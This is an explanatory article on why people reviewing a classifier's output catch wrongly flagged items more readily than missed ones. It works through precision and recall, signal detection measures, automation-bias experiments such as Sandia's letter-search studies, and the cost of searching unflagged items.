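# Why people reviewing a classifier notice false positives more readily than false negatives, and how interface design can reduce the difference

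## The two kinds of classifier error and what counts as noticing one

A classifier is a computer program that sorts items into classes, such as harmful and harmless messages, or medical scans with and without a tumour. All classifiers make mistakes, so organisations often ask a person to review the output. The reviewer may encounter false positives, which are items flagged wrongly, and false negatives, which are items that should have been flagged but were not. In many experiments, though not all, reviewers catch false positives more often than false negatives. Psychologists, interface designers and specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have proposed several causes for the difference and built interfaces to reduce it. Their findings are hard to compare without exact definitions of the errors and of what it means to notice one.

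Most classifiers score each item and flag those whose score reaches a threshold chosen by the people who run them. In *AI Outside In*, an explainer for Google, Weinberger imagines a smile detector that scores a toothy grin at 9 out of 10 and Clint Eastwood's fainter smile at 5. If the threshold is 6, the detector does not flag Eastwood, although he is smiling. A false negative, or miss, is an item like this one, which belongs to the target class but is not flagged. A false positive is an item that is flagged but does not belong to the target class, such as a scowl that scores 7.

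Suppose a messaging service runs a classifier over 10,000 messages, 200 of which are harmful. The classifier flags 250 messages, and 150 of those are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 100 (false positives) | 250 |
| Unflagged | 50 (misses) | 9,700 | 9,750 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the class sought, here 150 of 250, or 60%. Recall is the share of items in that class that the classifier flagged, here 150 of 200, or 75%. Prevalence is the share of all items that belong to the class, here 2%. When prevalence is this low, overall accuracy is almost useless as a guide, because the classifier classifies 98.5% of the messages correctly and a program that flagged nothing would still get 98% right.

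Two in five flags are wrong, while only about one in 195 unflagged messages is a miss. Most of the misses are near the threshold. The 500 messages that scored just below it include 35 misses, while the other 9,250 include 15, or roughly one in 600. Lowering the threshold to flag those 500 messages would raise recall to 92.5%, but it would also flag 465 more harmless messages and reduce precision to about 25%.

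Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each error does, which varies with the use. Weinberger points out that airport body scanners buzz at many harmless passengers because a pat-down is minor compared with a missed weapon, whereas a false alarm that leads to the removal of a healthy kidney is a disaster. Vanderbilt University's teaching slides, *False Positives and False Negatives*, give rough numbers for film recommendations. A bad recommendation causes the viewer 0.6 units of annoyance, while failing to recommend a good film causes between 0 and 0.01, mostly because the viewer never learns of it. In that example, a miss does little harm partly because nobody notices it. A missed tumour goes unnoticed just as easily but does great harm, which is a reason to consider an error's harm separately from whether anyone notices it.

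### Two catch rates

A reviewer counts as noticing a false positive if they object to the flag, and as noticing a miss if they add the flag that the classifier left out. Every review has two catch rates, the share of false positives that the reviewer notices and the share of misses that the reviewer notices. In the message example, the first is out of 100 false positives and the second is out of 50 misses. A miss counts as uncaught even if the reviewer never opened the message.

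Rates are necessary because the two errors are seldom equally common. A reviewer who catches 80% of the service's 100 false positives and 80% of its 50 misses will report 80 false positives and 40 misses. Anyone who only counts the reports will wrongly conclude that the reviewer notices false positives twice as readily. If the service had lowered its threshold, it would have produced 565 false positives and 15 misses, and the same reviewer's reports would have been far more imbalanced.

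A catch rate also doesn't show by itself whether a reviewer can tell errors from correct decisions. A reviewer who clears every flag catches all 100 false positives but also rejects the 150 correct flags. One who flags everything the classifier left alone catches all 50 misses but also flags 9,700 harmless messages. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the same problem with a memory test in which a person sees only the 25 faces they studied earlier and says yes to every one. The person scores 100%, but someone with no memory at all could get the same score by always saying yes. The test therefore also needs to include faces the person didn't study. Likewise, a reviewer's catch rate for false positives should be read beside the share of correct flags the reviewer rejects, and the catch rate for misses beside the share of harmless unflagged messages the reviewer flags.

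People who lose trust in a classifier may dismiss its alerts without checking whether they are wrong. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, describes a ward nurse who receives her third sepsis alert of the night for patients she considers stable, after weeks of similar alerts, and dismisses it by reflex. If every dismissal of a false alert counted as noticing the error, she would score very well, even though she would dismiss a correct alert the same way. Earlier research summarised in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) found that false alarms do more than misses to make people stop acting on an aid's alarms. This could mean that people notice false alarms more readily, as Matzen and colleagues suggest, but a drop in trust affects how people respond to later alarms and does not measure how many wrong ones they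 recognised.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to study perception. It distinguishes between how well people can tell a signal from noise and how readily they report a signal. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using the theory for people who oversee AI. Sensitivity is then how well the overseer detects errors, and response bias is how readily the overseer reports an error given some evidence of one.

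The theory supposes that each output gives the reviewer a certain strength of evidence that something is wrong. Errors give stronger evidence on average than correct outputs do, but both vary, and the two distributions overlap. The reviewer objects whenever the evidence exceeds some level, the criterion. Write H for the catch rate and F for the rate of objecting to correct output. The function z turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.98) is about 2. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas for sensitivity, d′, and for the criterion, c:

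d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell errors from correct output. A negative c means a reviewer who objects readily, and a positive c one who objects reluctantly. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, and then the meanings swap.)

Suppose two reviewers check the 250 flagged messages. Reviewer A catches 84 of the 100 false positives and wrongly clears 24 of the 150 correct flags, so H is 0.84 and F is 0.16. That gives a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2 and a c of 0. Reviewer B catches 98 false positives but wrongly clears 75 correct flags, so H is 0.98 and F is 0.50, which gives a d′ of about 2 − 0 = 2 and a c of about −1. B's catch rate is 14 points higher because B objects to more flags, but B is no better than A at telling a wrong flag from a right one.

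The same arithmetic can also make the two catch rates themselves differ. A reviewer might ignore the flags, read all 10,000 messages, and call a message harmful only when the evidence is strong. Such a reviewer might recognise half of the harmful messages and mistake 2% of the harmless ones for harmful.

| | Errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly objected to | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged messages | 98 of 100 (98%) | 75 of 150 (50%) | about 2 | about −1 |
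| Unflagged messages | 25 of 50 (50%) | 194 of 9,700 (2%) | about 2 | about +1 |

The reviewer catches 98% of the false positives and 50% of the false negatives. This difference comes entirely from a strict standard for the word "harmful", which makes it easy to remove a flag and hard to add one. None of it comes from the flags, inattention or any special difficulty in seeing what is absent. The example assumes that the misses are no harder to recognise than the harmful messages the classifier found. Real misses may be subtler, and then sensitivity would differ too. Comparing catch rates alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

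A reviewer who misses errors because of a strict standard may need only a different instruction, while one who cannot see the errors needs better information or a better display. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual reason is a change in response bias, and remedies for that would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity instead. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe how to tell the two apart in long monitoring tasks. When sensitivity falls, people detect fewer targets and raise more false alarms. When their standard becomes stricter, they detect fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. If they raised almost no false alarms to begin with, however, that number can barely fall, and the two explanations are hard to distinguish.

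Reviewers seldom object to correct output, and in the image experiments by Matzen and colleagues they agreed with it almost every time. Their rate of wrong objections can therefore be exactly 0, which has no z value, so d′ cannot be calculated. The most common correction replaces the 0 with 0.5 divided by the number of correct items, but this distorts comparisons between groups of very different sizes, such as flagged and unflagged messages. A reviewer who catches half of the errors in each group and never objects wrongly would have a corrected d′ of about 2.7 for the flagged messages, with 150 correct items, and about 3.9 for the unflagged ones, with 9,700. The reviewer appears to be better at finding misses only because there were more chances to object wrongly. The formulas also assume that both distributions are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the second assumption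 particularly suspect.

### Omission and commission

Much of the older evidence comes from research on automation in cockpits and control rooms, which uses terms for human errors that are easy to confuse with machine errors. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka defines an omission error as a person's failure to notice a problem because an automated aid did not detect it, and a commission error as a person's decision to follow a wrong directive from the aid without checking it or despite other evidence. Each of these human errors follows a machine error. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of prescribing mistakes, people made omission errors when the software gave no alert and commission errors when they acted on a false positive alert.

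Map-makers also use "commission" and "omission", but for the classifier's errors rather than the reviewer's. UCGIS's *Ground Verification and Accuracy Assessment*, a reference entry on checking maps against the ground, treats the commission error rate as the complement of user's accuracy, which is precision, and the omission error rate as the complement of producer's accuracy, which is recall. In a worked example from Cal Poly Humboldt, a classifier labels 27 sites as water and gets 6 of them wrong, a commission error of 22%. By that usage, the message classifier has a commission error of 40% and an omission error of 25% before anyone reviews its output. In the automation sense, a reviewer makes an omission error only by leaving one of the classifier's 50 misses in place.

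From here on, "false positive" and "miss" refer to the classifier's errors, which the reviewer either catches or overlooks. "Omission" and "commission" refer to the human's errors and appear only where a study's results depend on them. The automation sense is still current, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) and *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) both extend it to language models that consult a tool, with the model in the human's place.

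In Skitka's first study, students caught more of an automated aid's misses than its wrong directives, the reverse of the usual pattern. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights, and half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive on six others. The students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that their gauges were always right. On average, they overlooked 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for the students without the aid, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. They therefore caught about 59% of the aid's misses and about 35% of its wrong directives. The scoring may explain some of this difference, because any response to a silent event counted as noticing it, even a wrong one, while a wrong directive counted as caught only if the student did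 something other than what it said. The students were also steering with a joystick throughout, and a directive told them which button to press, so they could obey it without checking the gauges.

The prescribing experiment provides weak evidence for the opposite pattern. Participants with faulty support made 13.5% more omission errors than commission errors, but the difference was significant in only one of the three conditions, which combined simple cases with interruptions.

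### Single outputs and the classifier as a whole

Noticing an error can serve two purposes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight from systemic oversight. In real-time oversight, a person overrides single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a person watches the system's behaviour over many cases, as when a designer checks whether its performance has drifted, and then recalibrates, redesigns or retrains it.

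Catching false positives more often than misses affects these two jobs differently. A reviewer might read all 10,000 messages, judge every flag correctly, raise no false objections and catch half of the misses. This is useful as real-time oversight, because it cuts the number of harmful messages that get through from 50 to 25. But the reviewer then knows of only 175 harmful messages, 150 that the classifier flagged and 25 that it missed, and so estimates recall at 150 out of 175, or 86%, when it is actually 75%. The reviewer's precision estimate of 60% is correct, which may make the recall estimate look more trustworthy than it is. A manager who reads both estimates might well leave the threshold unchanged, although 35 of the classifier's 50 misses scored just below it.

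Overlooked false positives also make a classifier look better than it is. A reviewer who overlooks half of them will put precision at 80%. That mistake takes less work to discover, because a second person can reread the 250 flagged messages in an afternoon, whereas a full search for the remaining false negatives means rereading the other 9,750.

People do not always judge a machine by the errors they notice, though. Skitka's students underrated their aid, even though they overlooked two in five of the events it failed to announce and by the reasoning above should have overrated it. The aid announced 94% of events, and their average estimate was 81%. Matzen and colleagues also asked people to estimate the model's accuracy, separately from judging the images. In the experiment that varied that accuracy, 98 of 208 people guessed too low and 42 too high. A low opinion of a classifier is therefore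 poor evidence that a reviewer has been finding its errors.

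## Experiments in which people check a model's marks on images

The most direct measurements of how often people catch a model's false positives and false negatives come from five experiments by Matzen and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a United States government research centre. All five used the same task. People looked for a T with an exactly centred crossbar in grey, cloudy pictures that each held ten letters. The other letters, called Ls, had the same two strokes but an off-centre crossbar. Letters could lie sideways or upside down, and some were hard to make out against the cloud. People clicked "Target Present" or "Target Absent" for each picture and moved on without learning whether they were right.

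In the first experiment, people worked without help. In the other four, some pictures had a blue box around one letter. The researchers told participants that a machine learning algorithm drew a box around any shape it identified as a T, drew none if it found no T, and might not always be accurate. The researchers actually placed the boxes themselves. A real detector tends to fail on unusual pictures, so people may overlook its errors because those pictures are harder. In these experiments, the Ts and Ls occupied matched positions, so an unboxed T was no fainter on average than a boxed one.

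Each person judged 120 pictures, 72 of which contained a T. A false positive was a box around an L in a picture with no T, and a miss was a T in a picture with no box. Some pictures had both errors, with a T in one place and a box around an L in another. The catch rates below exclude these pictures because a person could correctly answer "Target Present" either by finding the T or by believing the wrong box.

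The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each received $2. Matzen and colleagues excluded anyone who failed three or more of ten attention checks or judged fewer than 60% of the pictures correctly.

| Experiment | What varied | People recruited | People left after exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (no boxes) | 58 | 37 |
| 2 | Model accuracy, from 50% to 95% | 216 | 208 |
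| 3 | Mix of errors | 669 | 587 |
| 4 | Which pictures the instructions stressed | 347 | 303 |
| 5 | Which model errors the instructions warned about | 345 | 300 |

### Catch rates for wrong boxes and missing boxes

In Experiment 2, the model made equal numbers of false positives, misses and combined errors. In Experiment 3, some lists contained only one kind of error, so the two catch rates in each Experiment 3 row below come from different people.

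| | Model accuracy | False positives caught | Misses caught | Errors of each kind per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, mixed errors | 70% | 94% | 66% | 12 |
| | 80% | 97% | 67% | 8 |
| | 90% | 89% | 52% | 4 |
| Experiment 3, one kind of error | 70% | 78% | 48% | 36 |
| | 80% | 74% | 43% | 24 |
| | 90% | 64% | 37% | 12 |

The gap is between 27 and 37 percentage points in every row. People in Experiment 2 almost always agreed with correct boxes, so a general readiness to reject boxes cannot explain it. The gap also does not depend on people attending to easier errors in the same list, since those whose model made only misses still caught fewer than half of them.

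Response times suggest that people overlooked false positives and misses for different reasons. In the single-error lists of Experiment 3, people who wrongly accepted a false positive answered faster than people who rejected one, perhaps because they had not looked properly inside the box. For misses, right and wrong answers took about equally long, so many people who overlooked an unboxed T had apparently searched for it and failed to find it.

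Most people caught all or nearly all of the false positives, but some caught almost none. Out of roughly 30 people per list, five accepted every false positive or all but one or two with the 70% accurate model, and eleven did with the 90% accurate model. The 64% average in the last row therefore doesn't describe a typical reviewer well.

People's beliefs about the model also mattered, at least when it was bad. When the model was right only half the time, Matzen and colleagues found that people who guessed its accuracy correctly gave the right answer on 85% of the pictures where it had erred, compared with 67% for those who overestimated it. Nearly all of that difference came from pictures with an unmarked T. The people who overestimated the model could still tell an L from a T inside a box, but they did not search the rest of the picture.

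### Changing the mix of errors

Experiment 3 also had lists that mixed false positives and misses in different proportions. Each cell below gives the catch rate for false positives, then the catch rate for misses.

| Share of errors that were false positives | 70% accurate model | 80% accurate model | 90% accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 69% / 46% | 71% / 39% | 50% / 26% |
| Half | 66% / 41% | 58% / 30% | 62% / 36% |
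| Two thirds | 58% / 44% | 73% / 33% | 89% / 44% |

The difference between the two catch rates was statistically significant in eight of the nine lists. The exception was the list from the 70% accurate model with mostly false positives, where people caught 58% of the false positives and 44% of the misses (p = 0.21). This is weak evidence that the gap ever closes, because people still caught more false positives than misses, and individual catch rates in that list varied so much that a test with about 30 people could easily fail to detect a 14-point difference.

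With the 90% accurate model, the catch rate for false positives rose from 50% to 89% as their share of the errors rose from one third to two thirds. The catch rate for misses rose from 26% to 44%, but this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). People also spent longer on the pictures with a missed T. Matzen and colleagues suggest that errors which are easy to notice keep people alert to errors in general. If so, a model that made only misses would be hard to review both because misses are hard to notice and because it would make no obvious errors to keep reviewers alert. The results for the 70% accurate model fit this explanation much less well, because the catch rate for false positives drifted down as they became more common.

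### Instructions and warnings

Experiments 4 and 5 reused the lists from Experiment 2 with models that were 70%, 80% and 90% accurate, and added a screen of instructions. In Experiment 4, the added screen told people which pictures were most important to get right. In Experiment 5, it also warned them about particular model errors. Each cell again shows false positives caught first and misses caught second.

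| Instruction | 70% accurate model | 80% accurate model | 90% accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get all pictures right | 41% / 28% | 33% / 20% | 55% / 30% |
| Pictures with a T matter most | 49% / 28% | 43% / 29% | 54% / 35% |
| Pictures without a T matter most | 69% / 51% | 44% / 36% | 58% / 38% |
| Look out for any model error | 49% / 35% | 64% / 35% | 63% / 41% |
| Look out for false positives | 29% / 19% | 55% / 31% | 56% / 38% |
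| Look out for misses | 41% / 30% | 45% / 31% | 44% / 32% |

Warning people specifically about misses barely helped. People who were told that a missed T was the most concerning type of error, and were asked to take special care with pictures that had no box, still caught less than a third of the misses. The three warnings in Experiment 5 did not differ significantly in their effect on misses. A general warning about model errors raised the catch rates for both misses and false positives compared with the plain request to get all pictures right.

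People caught the most misses when the instructions stressed the pictures without a T. In Experiment 4, people with that instruction caught 51%, 36% and 38% of the misses, significantly more than the 28%, 20% and 30% that people caught when all pictures mattered equally. Reviewers can see which pictures have no box but not which have no T, so anyone trying hard to get the pictures without a T right will look carefully at the unboxed ones and find some of the missed Ts. Response times support this explanation, because people with that instruction took longer over missed Ts even when they failed to find them.

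In Experiment 5, the same emphasis came with a warning that the model might put a box around something that was not a T, and the advantage for misses disappeared. Matzen and colleagues conclude that the warning drew people's attention back to the boxes. Their account doesn't explain why the warning about misses did not work, since it should have led people to search the unboxed pictures. Until someone repeats the comparison, the advantage of stressing target-absent pictures is promising but has no settled explanation.

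Warnings have also had mixed effects in research on computer aids for reading mammograms. Matzen and colleagues cite experiments by Kunar and Watson in which warning people that the aid could lead them to miss a cancer had little effect, but telling them not to use its cues at all improved their performance when the aid was wrong. *The message matters*, a later study of such aids, cites the same research as showing that people searched more thoroughly after being told that the aid was less accurate. People may find it more useful to know how often the aid fails than which kind of error to watch for.

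### Who did the checking

The instruction to get all pictures right added very little to what people in Experiment 2 had read, and the pictures and boxes were the same, but the catch rates were far lower. They fell from 94%, 97% and 89% to 41%, 33% and 55% for false positives, and from 66%, 67% and 52% to 28%, 20% and 30% for misses.

The experiments differed mainly in whom they recruited. Experiment 2 admitted only workers with Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification, which the marketplace gives to people with a long record of good work. Too few workers had it to fill the larger experiments, so Experiments 3 to 5 also admitted workers without it. Matzen and colleagues report that workers without the qualification were more likely to accept the model's output without examining it. Anyone who looked inside the box could tell an L from a T, so the 33% catch rate for false positives mostly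 reflects how many people looked.

The gap between the catch rates for the two kinds of error was also smaller among these less careful workers, at 13, 13 and 25 points instead of 28, 30 and 37. People who check nothing catch no errors of either kind, so they show no gap. A small gap can therefore be a sign of careless review.

### How much of the gap is ordinary search difficulty

A T that the model missed is hard to find partly because any T in these pictures is hard to find. In Experiment 1, where there were no boxes, people found about 74% of the Ts. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues report in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, a summary of the Sandia research, that unaided people correctly judged 90% of the pictures without a T. So there was a gap of about 16 points even without a model. Subtracting it from the gaps in Experiment 2 gives a rough idea of what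 the boxes added.

| Model accuracy | Gap with boxes | Gap without boxes | Added by the boxes | Part due to finding fewer Ts | Part due to judging T-free pictures better or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 28 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 80% | 30 | 16 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 90% | 37 | 16 | 21 | 22 | −1 |

With the 70% accurate model, people found 66% of the unboxed Ts, 8 points fewer than people who had no boxes. They also judged T-free pictures slightly better when a wrong box appeared, perhaps because the box showed them which letter to inspect. Ordinary search difficulty accounted for more than half of the gap between noticing wrong boxes and noticing missed Ts. With the 90% accurate model, more than half of the gap appeared only when people had a model that left the T unboxed. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) compared aided and unaided accuracy in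 the same way. Misses reduced accuracy on pictures with a T at every level of model accuracy, while wrong boxes reduced accuracy on T-free pictures only at the highest level.

These subtractions are not fully reliable because Experiment 1 recruited ordinary workers and Experiment 2 recruited masters. Masters would probably have found more than 74% of the Ts without help, in which case the missing box reduced the share they found by more than 8 points.

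Experiment 3 drew on ordinary workers, like Experiment 1, and seems to allow a fairer comparison. In its single-error lists, people found only 48%, 43% and 37% of the unboxed Ts, which implies a much larger drop in detection. But the rule for excluding people worked differently once there were boxes. Without boxes, a person who clicked at random usually scored below 60%, and the researchers removed 21 of the 58 participants. With boxes, a person who never searched and just agreed with the model would score 70%, 80% or 90% and stay in the analysis while catching no errors. The averages in Experiment 3 include people like this, so they probably overstate how much a missing box affects a person who is trying. The two biases run in opposite directions, and the experiments give no way to measure either.

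People with boxes may also have applied a stricter standard before reporting a T. People in Experiment 1 found 74% of the Ts and wrongly reported one in about 10% of the T-free pictures, which gives a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about 0.3. In Experiment 2, people almost never reported a T in a T-free picture without a box. If they did so 1% of the time, finding 66% of the unboxed Ts gives a d′ of about 2.7 and a c of about 1.0. By these figures, people with boxes were no worse at telling a T from an L but were more reluctant to report a T. Skipping some searches would not produce this pattern by itself, because it would reduce correct and mistaken reports by the same proportion, and mistaken reports fell much more. However, the masters may have been more careful, so differences in recruitment make this comparison uncertain too.

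Having the same people work with and without the model is a cleaner design. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first without AI results and then three times with sham AI results. This removes the recruitment problem, but the sham results were wrong for only 12 X-rays, and just four of those errors were misses.

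### Counting animals with boxes removed or added

De Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024) also manipulated boxes by hand in *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, using a task with many targets per picture. Mechanical Turk workers counted the sea creatures in aquarium photographs, and about 36 people saw each version of the boxes. In one version, the researchers removed half of the correct boxes, which reduced recall to 50%. In another, they kept all the correct boxes and added an equal number in random places, which reduced precision to 50%.

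| Boxes shown | Average counting error | Average time per picture | Trust score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 animals | 18.6 s | – |
| All correct | 1.5 | 17.0 s | 63.7 |
| Half removed | 2.2 | 17.9 s | 23.9 |
| Spurious boxes added | 2.5 | 21.9 s | 28.8 |

People counted significantly worse when boxes were missing or spurious than when every box was correct. The average counting errors for missing and spurious boxes are close, but they don't show whether people caught both kinds of mistake equally often. Counting error is the absolute difference between a person's answer and the true number of animals, so someone who overlooks two fish and counts two others twice gets a perfect score. People were also off by 1.5 animals on average when every box was correct, so some of the error did not come from the detector's mistakes.

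The two versions also contained different numbers of mistakes. In a picture with ten animals, removing half of the boxes creates five misses, while doubling the boxes creates ten false positives. A person who caught 80% of each and made no other mistakes would be off by one animal in the first case and by two in the second. People could therefore have caught a higher share of the false positives and still made similar counting errors in both versions, but the similar errors don't show that they did.

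Spurious boxes slowed people down significantly but missing boxes did not, so people apparently spent little extra time looking for unmarked animals. Yet their trust fell at least as much when boxes were missing as when boxes were spurious. With half the animals unmarked, the fault was hard to overlook, and people could tell that the detector missed animals without finding every one.

In a newer study, *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 120 people adjusted a detector's boxes on driving photographs, and the researchers scored how closely each box fitted its object. The score covered only objects that already had a box, so cars the detector had missed did not affect it. There can be many such cars. When the researchers relabelled the 97 photographs to obtain a reliable standard, they added 430 objects to the 566 in the original labels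 and removed only 41. Nearly all the additions were cars that were small, partly hidden or at the edge of the picture.

### When a wrong box is hard to judge

Matzen and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the Sandia experiments. With the 90% accurate model in Experiments 2, 4 and 5, each person saw only four false positives and four misses, so catching one more or one fewer changed that person's catch rate for that type of error by 25 percentage points. The stakes were also low, since participants received no feedback and no bonus for accuracy, and a missed T harmed nobody. Radiologists or weapons inspectors might check more carefully than online workers earning $2.

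The task's design also makes false positives easy to catch. A reviewer can judge a box by looking at one letter, which Gastelum and colleagues call trivially easy for anyone paying attention. They also tried a harder version with photographs of real structures. The target was the curved cooling tower found at many power stations, and the distractors included smokestacks and windmills. The simulated model was right 80% of the time. Novices did worse with a wrong output than with no model, and they often accepted false positives because they were unsure what they were looking at. Wrong outputs did not make a small group of nuclear experts from Sandia do worse than they did with no model, though the experts still handled false positives better than misses. Gastelum and colleagues recommend lower thresholds because false positives are easier to correct, but for novices that depends on having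 a more knowledgeable colleague to ask.

Medical images show the same dependence on expertise. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists check 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the walls of blood vessels, once with AI marks and once without. Without the marks, the three residents with a year or less of experience in brain imaging gave the lowest suspicion rating to places the AI had wrongly marked in 19 of 30 judgements. With the marks, they did so in only 7 of 30. The three most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. The study concentrated on false positives and does not compare them with misses, but it does show that a mark can lead a reviewer to suspect an aneurysm where there is none. Two radiologists also said they would feel obliged to follow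 up on a marked finding they doubted, for fear of legal trouble, so a reviewer may recognise a false positive and still not reject it.

Face recognition systems can falsely match two strangers who look so alike that almost anyone would struggle to tell them apart. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested 801 people on false matches from four commercial systems. The reviewers caught some of the errors, but their success varied with the system, and they did worse on false matches from stricter security settings. A stricter setting removes the less similar pairs, so the remaining false matches are probably the ones a person is also most likely to accept.

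## Why a missing item gives the reviewer nothing to check

People in the Sandia experiments could check a wrong box by looking at one letter, but to find a missed T they had to search the whole picture. One explanation of why reviewers catch more false positives than misses is that a similar difference exists for every kind of classifier.

The reviewer can see which items the classifier flagged, and can identify a false positive by judging that one item. To identify a false negative, they first have to think of an unflagged item as one that might deserve a flag, and nothing in the output shows where to start. Finding every false negative therefore requires judging every unflagged item, which is the work people use classifiers to avoid.

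*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about answer keys, which list every answer an examiner should accept. A reviewer can challenge a wrong entry because it is on the page, but to find a missing one they have to solve the original problem again. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI-written medical notes, where an omission "leaves no text to point at". Both groups tested language models as reviewers, so their finding that added content is easier to catch than missing content is not evidence about people.

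A missing item leaves the reviewer less to check in some kinds of output than in others. A harmful message that the classifier missed is still in the queue without a flag, and anyone who opens it can read it. But when an AI-written summary leaves out a patient's allergy, a reviewer who reads only the summary cannot find the error, however carefully they read. They need the source or a prior idea of what such a summary should contain.

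### What each kind of error costs to find

In the example of the messaging service, suppose a reviewer reads the messages in random order and spends ten seconds on each.

| | Flagged messages | Unflagged messages |
|---|---|---|
| Number of messages | 250 | 9,750 |
| Errors among them | 100 | 50 |
| Messages read per error met | 2.5 | 195 |
| Reading time per error met | 25 seconds | 32.5 minutes |
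| Time to read them all | 42 minutes | 27 hours |

Even a reviewer who recognises every error on sight has to read 78 times as much to find a miss as to find a false positive. Starting with the 500 messages just below the threshold would reduce the reading to 14 messages per miss, but it would not uncover the 15 misses with lower scores.

When reviewers make mistakes, their objections to unflagged messages can also be less reliable than their objections to flags. The reviewer described earlier, who had a strict standard for the word "harmful", would find 25 misses in the 27 hours and raise 194 mistaken objections. Only 11% of this reviewer's objections to unflagged messages would be right, compared with 57% of their objections to flags. People acting on the objections would soon have reason to distrust the ones about misses.

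The share of unflagged items that are misses follows from three numbers. If p is the prevalence, r the recall and f the share of all items that the classifier flags, then

share of unflagged items that are misses = p(1 − r) / (1 − f)

With a prevalence of 0.02, a recall of 0.75 and 2.5% of messages flagged, the share of unflagged messages that are misses is 0.0051, or one in 195. As recall improves, the remaining misses take longer to find. If the classifier reached 95% recall with the same 100 false positives, only ten misses would remain among 9,710 unflagged messages, and finding each one would take about 2.7 hours of random reading.

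Higher prevalence has the opposite effect. Suppose half of the 10,000 messages were harmful and the classifier kept its recall of 75% and its precision of 60%. It would flag 6,250 messages, 2,500 of them wrongly, and leave 1,250 harmful ones among the other 3,750. On average, the reviewer would find a false positive every 2.5 flagged messages and a miss every three unflagged ones. Misses carry no mark, so the reviewer has to search the unflagged messages for them, but the 78-fold difference in messages read per error found comes almost entirely from the rarity of harmful messages.

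### Learning and reasoning from what is absent

Apart from the effort of searching, absence may be harder to learn from. Animals tend to learn faster when the presence of something in a picture signals a reward than when its absence does, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. In an experiment in *Production and perception rules underlying visual patterns*, eight pigeons learned to tell patterns with a flaw in the colouring from patterns without one. Four earned food by pecking at the flawed images and four by pecking at the flawless ones, and the first group learned significantly faster (p = 0.029). With groups this small, a p-value that low is possible only if every bird in one group learned before every bird in the other.

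*Mechanisms of object recognition*, a review of research on pigeons, attributes the effect to how animals learn from errors in their predictions. When the rewarded pictures share a feature, the bird sees that feature every time it earns food and soon responds to it. When the feature appears only in the unrewarded pictures, the bird must first learn to respond to each background separately. It can't learn to hold back when the feature appears until then, because it has to expect food before it can learn from not getting any.

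A reviewer who learns from feedback might be in a similar position. False positives all have a flag, so the reviewer knows where to look for what they have in common. False negatives share their lack of a flag with 9,700 correct decisions. The comparison is loose, though, because the experiment measured how quickly pigeons learned a rule over many rewarded trials, whereas most reviewers already know what a harmful message looks like and seldom find out whether they missed one. All eight pigeons eventually learned the colour task. None learned to spot a flaw in a pattern's orientation, whichever images earned food, so how hard the flaw was to see mattered more than whether its presence or absence was rewarded.

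Reviewers also have to reason differently about absence. A reviewer who accepts a flag can point to the words that justify it, but no particular words show that a summary leaves nothing out. Reviewers who conclude that it is complete are assuming they would have noticed a gap, and this assumption is less reliable the more likely they are to miss one.

Suppose one summary in five lacks something important, and a reviewer reads one and finds no gap. If the reviewer notices such gaps 95% of the time, the chance that something is missing falls from 20% to about 1%. If they notice only half of them, it falls to 11%. Reading the summary feels the same in both cases, so the reviewer can't tell them apart without knowing how often they notice gaps.

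### When a false positive is hard to reject

One judgement settles a false positive only if the reviewer can make that judgement correctly. The face-recognition experiment by Edakoth and colleagues shows how unreliable that judgement can be, even when both faces are side by side. Untrained volunteers each compared 12 pairs of high-quality photographs without a time limit. Nine pairs showed different people whom a commercial system had scored as similar, and three showed the same person twice.

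The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest range of security settings and 21% of those from the strictest. Their sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.8 to 1.2. They also rejected 33% of the true matches, counting "I am not sure" as a rejection, so part of their success at catching false matches came from a readiness to answer "different". Three quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged that answer.

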